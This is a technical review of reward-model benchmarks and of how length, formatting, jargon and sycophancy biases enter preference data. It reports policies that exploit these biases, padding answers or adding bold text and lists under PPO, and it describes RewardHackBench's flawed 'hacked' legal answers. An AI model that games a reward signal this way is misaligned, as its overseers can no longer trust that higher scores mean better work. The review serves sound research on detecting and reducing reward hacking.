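On the Hard comparisons, a high Safety score can offset low scores in other domains. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight open reward models on these comparisons. For harmful requests, the models scored the refusal higher in 89% to 98% of cases, but they scored the correct response higher in only 17% to 55% of cases in Chat and 25% to 52% in Code. A factual error may be a single word, which is harder to detect than the difference between a refusal and harmful instructions.

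Published averages need to be compared carefully for the same reason. *HARVE* averages over prompts instead of domains, which gives a version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B a Hard score of 54.7. Weighting the domains equally would give about 49. Wang and colleagues replaced some published scores in their comparison because another team had also averaged over prompts. The overall scores in *RM-OPD* leave out the Chat domain.

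### What a high Hard score proves

A reward model that always picked the shorter, plainer response would score 100% on Hard even if it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It would score about 50% on Normal and 0% on Easy. A milder version of the same bias is harder to notice. If w is −0.6 in the earlier example, the model scores 100% on Hard and Normal, and its Easy score drops to two out of three.

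SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, had by far the best Hard score among the top 20 models of 2024 but ranked only fourteenth overall, because it did worse when the correct response was the longer one.

Scoring responses with a DPO model can create a bias toward short answers if the model it started from is unavailable. The score is then the log-probability under the trained model, which falls with each extra token. When Liu, Yao and colleagues left out the starting model, the overall accuracy of four DPO models fell by 6 to 14 points. They did not test whether length was the reason.

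A high Hard score therefore means little without the Easy score. Most of the newer models in the table score above 90 on Easy, so they are unlikely to penalize length strongly. When a method raises the Hard score by reweighting data or editing a trained model, an evaluation on Hard alone, such as the one in *HARVE*, cannot show whether the method removed a bias or reversed it.

A reward model can score well on all three splits and still rely on style. As in the February example, a higher value for correctness can put the answers in the right order without reducing that reliance. With correctness worth 1.3 points and w still at 0.6, the Hard score is perfect. Liu, Zeng and colleagues take the small gaps between their models' scores on the splits as a sign of less biased preferences. That may be right, but better recognition of correct answers would also narrow the gaps.

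The splits can also hide opposing biases. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an update of the 2024 leader, scores 70.5 on Easy, 74.2 on Normal and 49.3 on Hard. A single value of w cannot explain why the Easy and Hard scores are both below the Normal score. The model might reward length and penalize Markdown, or its preferences might differ between domains. The nine separate cells would help distinguish these explanations.

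Comparing a reward model's scores for the three versions of the same correct response would measure its reliance on style more directly, but the versions are not clean counterfactual pairs. The short Chat responses are about a ninth as long as the detailed ones and must leave out information that some readers would want. Comparing the detailed and Markdown versions is somewhat better, although the Markdown version is still about 20% longer in Chat. Length is also slightly unbalanced in the Normal split. In Chat, the detailed incorrect responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, which puts a model that favors length at a slight disadvantage.

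Some evidence suggests that Hard scores predict how much a policy relies on style. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies trained on them with PPO. The higher a reward model's Hard score in Chat, the less its policy's result on a separate test of chat ability depended on length and Markdown. The comparison measured exploitation, which most benchmark studies do not, but it covered only four reward models.

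RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with performance on math, coding and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The team used Hard scores for math and safety but Normal scores for coding, which may have raised the correlation. All the models in the experiment also came from the same starting model. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, where starting models differed, the reward models with the best RM-Bench scores produced some of the worst policies.

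RM-Bench covers only two features of style. The paper mentions a reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that none of the benchmark's three splits would reveal.

### RewardHackBench

Other surface cues can mislead a reward model even when the responses are equally long. *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs that cover 13 attacks using such cues. Each pair has a sound response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw.

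Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The flaws include citing fake or unsupported authority, leaving out a necessary step in the reasoning, and siding too readily with the user. On average, the flawed answers are 1% longer than the sound ones. The remaining 419 pairs come from the original RewardBench and contain responses that are off topic or use polished writing to cover mistakes.

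Liu, Bo and colleagues set aside some of the legal pairs to develop their editing method and tested eight open reward models on the other 967. The models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Five of the eight fell below 50% on at least one attack.

The worst result was on "hedge stripping", where the hacked answer leaves out caveats that a careful lawyer would include. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the careful answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21%). A model whose scores didn't depend on the caveats would be right about half the time, so this one seems to favor answers without them. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B scored the careful answer higher in 40% of the same pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model in 77%.

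The models had very different weaknesses. On one attack that used fake or unsupported authority, scores ranged from 33.9% to 98.4%. Larger models were not reliably better, and a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 82.8% overall, compared with 79.9% for the InternLM2 model.

The eight models' average scores on RewardHackBench have a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with their Hard scores in the same paper. The Skywork model that scored 54.7 on Hard did best on RewardHackBench, with 84.1%. The correlation is very uncertain with only eight models, but it gives no reason to expect a reward model that resists length and Markdown to also resist false confidence or fake citations.

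RewardHackBench does not isolate reliance on the surface cue, because the two responses in a pair also differ in quality. In the legal pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote only the hacked answers, so inserting the errors may also have left traces in them.

### RMGAP

RM-Bench and RewardHackBench both treat style as a distraction. But when a user asks for a particular style, a reward model that ignored style would miss part of what makes a response good. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to such requests.

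The benchmark has 1,097 instances, each built from one original prompt. Language models wrote four responses to it that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each attribute has five levels, and any two of the four responses must differ by at least eight levels in total across the attributes. A language model then saw all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, designed to make that response the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 new prompts per instance.

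This design cancels out any fixed preference for a style. Suppose a reward model always scores longer responses higher. For any two responses, the longer one is better for one prompt and the shorter one is better for another, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 50%. It picks the best of the four responses for one prompt in four. The same is true of a model that always scores shorter responses higher, which could get a perfect Hard score on RM-Bench.

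Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and prompted language models. The highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% for picking one response out of four. They also measured consistency, the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt lead to the same ranking of the four responses. A model that ranked responses by length would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. Reward models that output a single score tended to do reasonably well on both measures, while prompted language models were more likely to gain on one while losing on the other.

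Some RMGAP results reverse the order on RM-Bench. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model leads its Qwen3-based counterpart by about ten points on RM-Bench, but its pairwise accuracy on RMGAP is slightly lower, at 68.0% against 70.0%. DPO models beat conventional reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points on RM-Bench, but in the Tulu 3 8B family, the reward model scored 62.7% on RMGAP and the DPO model 55.4%.

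The labels on RMGAP depend heavily on language models, which wrote the responses and prompts and did most of the quality control. Zhou and Li checked a random 20% of the instances by hand. Because the model writing each prompt was given the response it was meant to favor, some prompts may make the test easier by describing the desired style more explicitly than a real user would.

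## An automated search for spurious features in RewardBench 2

RM-Bench and RewardHackBench test cues that their developers picked in advance, so a cue nobody thought of goes unnoticed. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, searches a dataset for cues instead. On RewardBench 2, they ran only its first two stages, which propose cues and test them statistically.

### How the search works

GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without the labels, so it can't fit the patterns it proposes to the right answers. It is instructed to propose up to five surface patterns per batch that are specific, recur across examples and aren't essential to the task. For each pattern, it also writes a one-line Python expression that returns true or false for any text. For "more than 300 words", this could be `len(text.split()) > 300`.

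Some of these expressions contain mistakes, so a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each expression's output on the original batch matches the description. If it doesn't, GPT-4o rewrites the expression, for up to two rounds. UNMASK also merges duplicates, first by comparing descriptions and later by checking which patterns are true of mostly the same examples. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, 125 batches produced 625 proposals, and 172 patterns were left to test. The model calls for this part cost about $2.40.

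UNMASK then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. Suppose a feature appears in 40 of 100 chosen responses and 75 of 300 rejected ones. The odds of having the feature are 40 to 60 (0.67) among chosen responses and 75 to 225 (0.33) among rejected ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the feature and the label were unrelated. In the example, that probability is below 1%. But 100 irrelevant patterns would produce about five results below 5% by luck. UNMASK therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest of m with 0.05 × k/m. This keeps the expected share of findings that are false to at most 5%. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and occur at least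 five times.

UNMASK does all this on 70% of the data and repeats the test on the other 30%. Two final filters then remove more patterns. The first removes those that occur in more than 90% of a label's examples, because they may define the label. The second removes those with a precision below 35%, where precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the associated label. In the example above, precision is 40 out of 115, or about 35%.

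### Findings by subset

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search separately on each of the six subsets. The table gives the number of significant patterns in each subset and lists some of the main ones.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Associated label | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| | | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 0.81 |
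| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase, with a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
| | | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| | | Digits in the response | Rejected | 2.38 | 0.82 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| | | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
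| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | | | |

The number of significant patterns overstates the number of separate cues. In Focus, for example, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" count as two patterns. In most subsets, three-quarters of the responses are rejected ones, so even an irrelevant feature would have a precision of 0.75. The precision of 0.82 for long responses in Focus is only a little higher.

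A feature's odds ratio and precision together largely determine how many chosen and rejected responses have it. The held-out part of Math should contain about 55 chosen and 165 rejected responses. The figures for "step by step" are then consistent with the phrase appearing in 15 responses of each kind, or 27% of the chosen ones and 9% of the rejected ones. The figures for the longer phrase are consistent with 12 chosen responses and two rejected ones. By the same calculation, roughly 90% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones in Focus have more than 300 words.

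Some of these cues probably come from the way Malik and colleagues built the benchmark. In Focus, the rejected responses were generated from rewritten prompts, and if those prompts were more detailed than the originals, they would have produced longer answers. In Math, the responses came from eight models, ranging from specialised 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Let me help you solve this step by step" may just be a phrase that one of the stronger models often uses, in which case it would help identify which model wrote the answer.

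The result for Precise Instruction Following fits this explanation, since all four responses to each prompt come from the same model. But the subset has only 160 prompts, and the search could easily miss a cue of moderate size. A feature in 40% of chosen and 25% of rejected responses would typically get a p-value of about 0.004 in the larger part of the data, but with 95 candidates, a single real cue would need a p-value of about 0.0005 to pass. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface cues or only cues that their expressions can't capture.

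### Refusals, direction and shared prompts

The largest odds ratios are in Safety, where a refusal is the correct answer, so refusal phrases in the chosen responses mostly confirm that the labels are right. Digits and line breaks may be associated with the rejected responses for the same reason, since step-by-step instructions for something harmful tend to contain both.

The search had the same problem when Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on two datasets of movie reviews labeled by sentiment. It selected lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". They explain that such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. The same is true of "I can't help with that" in Safety. Instructing GPT-4o to avoid patterns essential to the task did not prevent either result.

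An apology is a better candidate for a spurious feature, because a refusal without one is just as correct. The paper's main text gives the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, but the full list gives it for any refusal phrase on a prompt about personal information. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5, which is consistent with their appearing in eight chosen responses and one rejected response out of about 540 in total. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 200. Scoring the counterfactual pair "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I can't help with that" would test whether a reward model relies on apologies.

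Ravuru and Srivastava write that the search recovers known biases of reward models, and they cite earlier work on length and formatting. This is misleading, because the search involved no reward model, and in Focus and Ties the cues go with the rejected response. A preference for long, formatted responses would lower a reward model's score in these subsets. In Factuality, where Markdown headers go with the chosen response, a preference for formatting would raise it. These effects would partly cancel in an average over the subsets, which could hide the preference.

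They also describe Ties as a subset built to be neutral in length. Malik and colleagues say only that they wrote its examples by hand with help from AI models and checked them, so a length difference in Ties is less surprising than that description suggests.

Fisher's test also assumes that responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. Ravuru and Srivastava describe each data point as a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Three such pairs from one prompt would share the chosen response, and counting it three times would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The published figures are more consistent with counting each response once. Even then, responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a typical length, so the p-values may be too high or too low.

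The held-out test doesn't solve this. It splits the data at random within each label, apparently without keeping the responses to a prompt together, so a quirk of one question can appear in both parts. In Ties, for example, the presence of house names from Harry Potter has an odds ratio of 3.6 for the chosen label, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise on that topic. Ties has only 102 questions, some with many responses, so one or two questions about Harry Potter could produce the pattern in both parts and make it appear to replicate.

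Comparing responses within each prompt would be closer to what a reward model has to do. Suppose the chosen response is always 50 words shorter than each alternative, but typical lengths range from 50 to 800 words depending on the prompt. Ranking by length would always find the right answer, yet a threshold of 300 words would barely separate the labels. For RewardBench 2, UNMASK only tests patterns within a single text, so it could not test whether being the shortest of the four responses predicts the label in any subset, including Precise Instruction Following.

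### Style checks in Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* instead measures how well style as a whole separates chosen from rejected responses. Its 2,830 questions come with criteria that reflect what the person asking wanted. Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to write one response that follows these criteria and one that avoids them. The different instructions might also have led to differences in style, so the team ran three checks for this.

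The first check compared wording and found that the two responses in a pair scored about 0.4 on average on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The chosen responses shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the user's criteria as the rejected ones. The team concludes that the responses differ mainly in whether they follow the criteria.

For the second check, they trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses without access to content. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including length, average sentence length and punctuation. Both trained on 80% of the data, split by user. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

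| Style features | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

The team takes these results as evidence that style cannot reliably identify the chosen response. But the six reward models in the third check scored only 60% to 68%, and the classifiers' average of about 64% is higher than three of those scores.

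The comparison may understate how well style distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, because the classifiers seem to have judged one response at a time, whereas a reward model has two to compare. If the classifiers' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, 64% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 69% on pairs, which would match or beat all six reward models. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own examples, so their accuracy shows only that the style cues are present. A reward model may get the same pairs right for other reasons.

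The third check gives better evidence about whether the reward models rely on spurious features. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every response, with instructions to keep the meaning but change the vocabulary and sentence structure. The six reward models' accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, so they evidently did not depend much on exact wording. However, a paraphrase can preserve length and overall structure, which were among the cues available to the second classifier.

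The team also reports that paraphrasing reduced the overlap between chosen and rejected responses from 0.404 to 0.344, and treats this as proof that paraphrasing erased any template. But lower overlap only means that the two responses became less alike, and a cue could still separate them. Rerunning the style classifiers on the paraphrased text would have been a better test. The baseline accuracies are also puzzling because they differ by up to 6.5 points from the same models' scores in the main results, which is more than any effect of paraphrasing.

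Reward models without any information about the user might also beat guessing for other reasons. The team points out that many personal criteria overlap with general good advice. For one question about a problem at work, the user wanted help communicating with a supervisor, and most people would prefer an answer that covered this. The rejected responses are also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones.

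The two approaches would work well together. A style classifier trained on RewardBench 2, with all the responses to a prompt kept on the same side of the train-test split, would measure how well the cues together predict the chosen response. UNMASK's patterns could show which features predict the chosen response in *Personalized RewardBench*.

### Searching the training data

Developers don't normally train reward models on RewardBench 2, so its cues cannot explain why a reward model relies on length or apologies. The same search on a training set could at least show which cues the model could have learned. This would take little extra work, because UNMASK's patterns are short programs that run on any text. The two preference datasets that Malik and colleagues used, from Skywork and Tulu, have about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs.

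Comparing the results for the two kinds of data would also make benchmark scores easier to interpret. If responses of more than 300 words tend to be chosen in the Skywork data, then many Focus cases are conflicting pairs for a reward model trained on it, and a high Focus score is some evidence that the model does not rely on the length cue. If the association has the same direction in both kinds of data, the model could get a high score by relying on the cue.

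But the thresholds would need to change. With 80,000 pairs, a feature found in 26% of chosen and 25% of rejected responses would be statistically significant, although its odds ratio is only 1.05. UNMASK's minimum odds ratio of 1.5 would exclude it, but it would also exclude somewhat stronger features that might still matter because they occur in so many pairs.

Other researchers have used different methods to look for features in human preference data. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), Movva and colleagues (2025) labeled features "bottom-up" in datasets that already contained human judgments, so they did not need a predefined list. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a predefined list with five categories, such as style and tone, and five options in each. The options for style include conciseness and format. GPT-4o is given both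 responses and the annotator's choice, and picks the option in each category that most likely explains that choice. This method cannot find a cue that is missing from the list, and its tags are GPT-4o's guesses about why people chose a response, whereas UNMASK counts properties of the text.

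## How length, formatting and flattery enter training data

Length is the easiest feature to measure in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response was chosen in three open datasets, then trained a reward model on each dataset. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a language model and calculated the correlation between reward-model score and length within each set of eight.

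| Dataset | Source of the preference | Longer response chosen | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The length skew in the data is modest, but reward-model scores correlate strongly with length. The skew is largest in RLCD, where no annotator compared the responses. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, following instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one.

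Some datasets have almost no length skew. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

### Routes into the data

Some annotators like longer or more formatted answers, and others are in a hurry. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, and search engines and language models to check facts, the gain was 3.2 points. This shows that careful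 labels are more useful, but not that the hasty ones favored length.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and that preference correlated negatively with safety scores.

A skew toward longer responses can also arise when annotators care only about quality. Suppose a strong model is right more often than a weak one and also writes 300 words where the weak one writes 150. Annotators who look only at correctness will still choose the longer response more often. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) compares this kind of correlation to the one between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, which both depend on wealth.

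Length differences in real datasets are hard to interpret. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that the responses Chatbot Arena visitors preferred averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others. The preferred responses also had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. In pairs from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, preferred responses averaged 325 words and the others 239. But each AlpacaEval pair compares a response from GPT-4 with one from another model, so the larger gap could reflect how GPT-4 judges, differences between the models, or both.

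To measure the effect of formatting on a judge, Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of formatting from responses without changing the words. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs, with emojis in 86.75% and with a list in 75.75%, counting ties as half. Labels from such a judge will carry these preferences into any dataset that uses them. The judge's instructions seem to matter, however. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, preferred responses averaged 198 words and the others 175. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately reduced the influence of format.

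Filtering can strengthen an existing skew. Developers often discard pairs when an existing reward model contradicts the label or has low confidence in it. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. A filter based on such a model will tend to keep pairs in which the longer response won and discard those in which the shorter one did.

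Mixing datasets may also introduce spurious cues. If half the annotators want terse answers and half want friendly ones, their preferences about content partly cancel out, and whatever both groups like, such as tidy formatting, becomes the most reliable cue. Liu and colleagues report that in early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format. They give no figures and describe the finding as under-studied.

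### From a small skew to a strong preference

The Bradley–Terry loss can turn a weak correlation into a consistent ranking even when training works correctly. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and the longer one is preferred 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. The loss is lowest when the longer response scores higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. The model then predicts the right probability for every pair, but it also ranks the longer response first every time. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning optimize the scores, so they would consistently favor longer responses.

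Real reward models use more information than this and fall in between. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two responses gets the higher score about 76% of the time. The comparison with 55.7% is rough because the sampled responses differ from the training pairs, but the preference for longer responses has clearly grown.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the skew by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT and Stack, this brought the correlation between score and length to about −0.1, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. Some of that loss is expected if the test pairs still favored longer responses. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so how often longer responses won cannot be the whole cause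 there. The model may have learned other signs of an unhelpful answer that tend to appear in short responses, or it may have acquired a preference for length in pretraining.

Another change to the data discarded nothing and added pairs in which a previously rejected response to the right prompt is preferred to a chosen response to some other prompt. Relevance to the prompt helps identify the preferred response in these pairs, while length helps little. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

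The preference for length had a large effect on policies. After PPO with the WebGPT reward model, responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as ordinary PPO policies did, with win rates of 56% versus 58% on WebGPT and 64% versus 63% on RLCD. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer responses. That bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because picking the longest of eight responses gave longer text but lower win rates on both datasets.

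### Five features in the Skywork data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five cues a reward model might learn: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). It compared people's preferences with those of four reward models (all trained on the 80,000 pairs of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2) and three language models acting as judges.

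For each feature they built 100 counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to amplify the feature, for example by adding technical terms, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would also measure anything else GPT-4o changes when it rewrites. The vagueness pairs are still not proper tests of a spurious feature, because an answer that loses its details also loses quality.

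Three people judged each pair, and the majority counted as the human preference. The paper reports two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The headline results are a skew above 60% and a miscalibration of 39.4%, but the features differ a lot, and a high skew is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward models to disagree with people. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often, so miscalibration for structure was low, at about 13%. For jargon, the models' skew was only 47.5%, but people preferred the jargon in just 20.9% of pairs. For length, the corresponding figures were 60.1% and 33.7%.

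The human majority labels are unreliable, especially for length. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one length pair in six. Three annotators choosing at random between two responses would all agree one time in four, although these annotators could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. No model could score close to zero miscalibration against such labels.

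Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of the biases in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but Liu and colleagues, who built the dataset, say the earlier Skywork data mix human preferences with synthetic data.

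The paper also correlated the features with preferences on the counterfactual pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with a strong reward model's, so on average people slightly disfavoured the amplified features while the reward model favoured them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, which obscures the more important point that the signs are opposite.

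This evidence doesn't prove that the training data caused the biases. For structure and jargon, the correlations in the data are at least in the direction that would explain the biases. For length and vagueness, the paper reports that correlations in the training sample were close to those in people's judgments of the counterfactual pairs. People mostly rejected the longer versions, so the Skywork data probably don't contain a surplus of longer winners that could explain the models' preference for length. All four reward models were also trained on the same data, so there is no model trained without it to compare them with. The language models used as judges had similar biases, and a stronger one for sycophancy, though they presumably weren't trained on Skywork's pairs. A reward model can also inherit a preference from the language model it starts from, as Christian and colleagues found with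 "Love" and "Freedom".

### Repair with counterfactual pairs

New data might remove the bias, whatever its cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The labels stayed the same, so a pair might now favor a plain response over one with jargon, for example. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with 250 ordinary pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

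| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the change in miscalibration could be chance.

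A blanket penalty on jargon could also explain the jargon results. People preferred the response without jargon in 79.1% of pairs, so a model that always chose that response would have a miscalibration of only 20.9%, even if it couldn't distinguish the cases where technical language helps. Training on this data favors such a penalty, because the jargon appears only in rejected responses. The same kind of training increases miscalibration when people like the feature, which may be why miscalibration rose for structure. The reward models could also have learned to detect edited text, since GPT-4o edited only the rejected responses.

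Kim and colleagues edited both length and content. From 699,000 pairs in the RLHFlow collection, they sampled about 50,000 in which the chosen response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote versions with the same meaning but a different length. In 47.43% of the sampled pairs, a small reward model reversed its preference in more than half of the comparisons with these versions. This figure measures the model's reliance on length in pairs selected for a long winner, not the share of labels that are wrong.

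They retrained a reward model on the reversed comparisons, along with pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. Its accuracy on pairs where people preferred a much shorter response rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. This removes the bias towards length, but 49.3% is about what guessing would get, and both versions of the model also scored close to guessing on RewardBench. However, a policy trained with the new reward model wrote responses about half as long, and its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. A reward model that mostly ignores length may help a policy that had been learning to pad its answers, even if it is poor at judging most other qualities.

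### Adding biased pairs on purpose

A more direct way to test whether data cause a bias is to add biased data. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in score and removed those containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in that format, always marking the formatted one as chosen. The table gives the share of 200 test pairs in which the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version.

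| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The training was otherwise the same, so this is direct causal evidence that a few hundred pairs can give a reward model a strong preference for a format.

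However, the conditions were ideal for the bias. In the added pairs, only format could explain the label, and no other training pair had the format, so there were no counterexamples. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the added ones. In ordinary data, formatted responses often lose, so producing the same effect would probably take many more pairs.

When Zhang and colleagues left UltraFeedback's formatted responses in the training data, the reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted every pair with either format, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. The formatted pairs already in the data therefore seem to have caused most of the bias, even though fewer than 2% of responses contained bold text.

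Deletion removed 57% of the pairs and lowered scores in the four RewardBench categories by about 4 to 8 points. A reward model with two outputs, trained to keep one of them uncorrelated with the amount of formatting, got equally close to 50% with little or no loss on RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that deletion leaves some bias, citing the 57.5% for bold text in the table. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the other deletion run gave 49.0%, so the remaining bias may be noise.

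Versions of Llama 3 8B trained with the biased reward models exploited the injected bias by writing more bold text and lists. The effect was larger when the model being trained kept generating new responses for the reward model to score, as in PPO, than when all the responses came from the starting model. A model can add a list to almost any answer much more easily than it can make the answer more accurate.

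### Curating 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the labels across a pool of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, rather than targeting a particular cue. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described what each task called for and how objective and controversial it was. Annotators used these descriptions to check labels. They could also run searches, run code or consult other models, but they made the final judgment. The team trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and looked for new pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong. Language models labeled the new pairs after seeing similar ones that people had already checked. The team repeated this process eight times.

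In the second stage, reward models and language models sorted the rest of the pool without further human labels. The team had trained one of the reward models only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with that model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models acting as judges. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

Most of the improvement depended on human input. In a test of one round of the first stage, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely raised the score.

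The new Skywork reward model was much more robust to style. It scored 86.5 on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, up from 49.3 for the earlier Skywork model, which was also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The new model had far more training data, but quantity alone does not explain the gain. A reward model the team trained on all the popular open preference datasets combined scored 70.2 on RM-Bench overall, compared with 92.8 for the model trained on the curated pairs.

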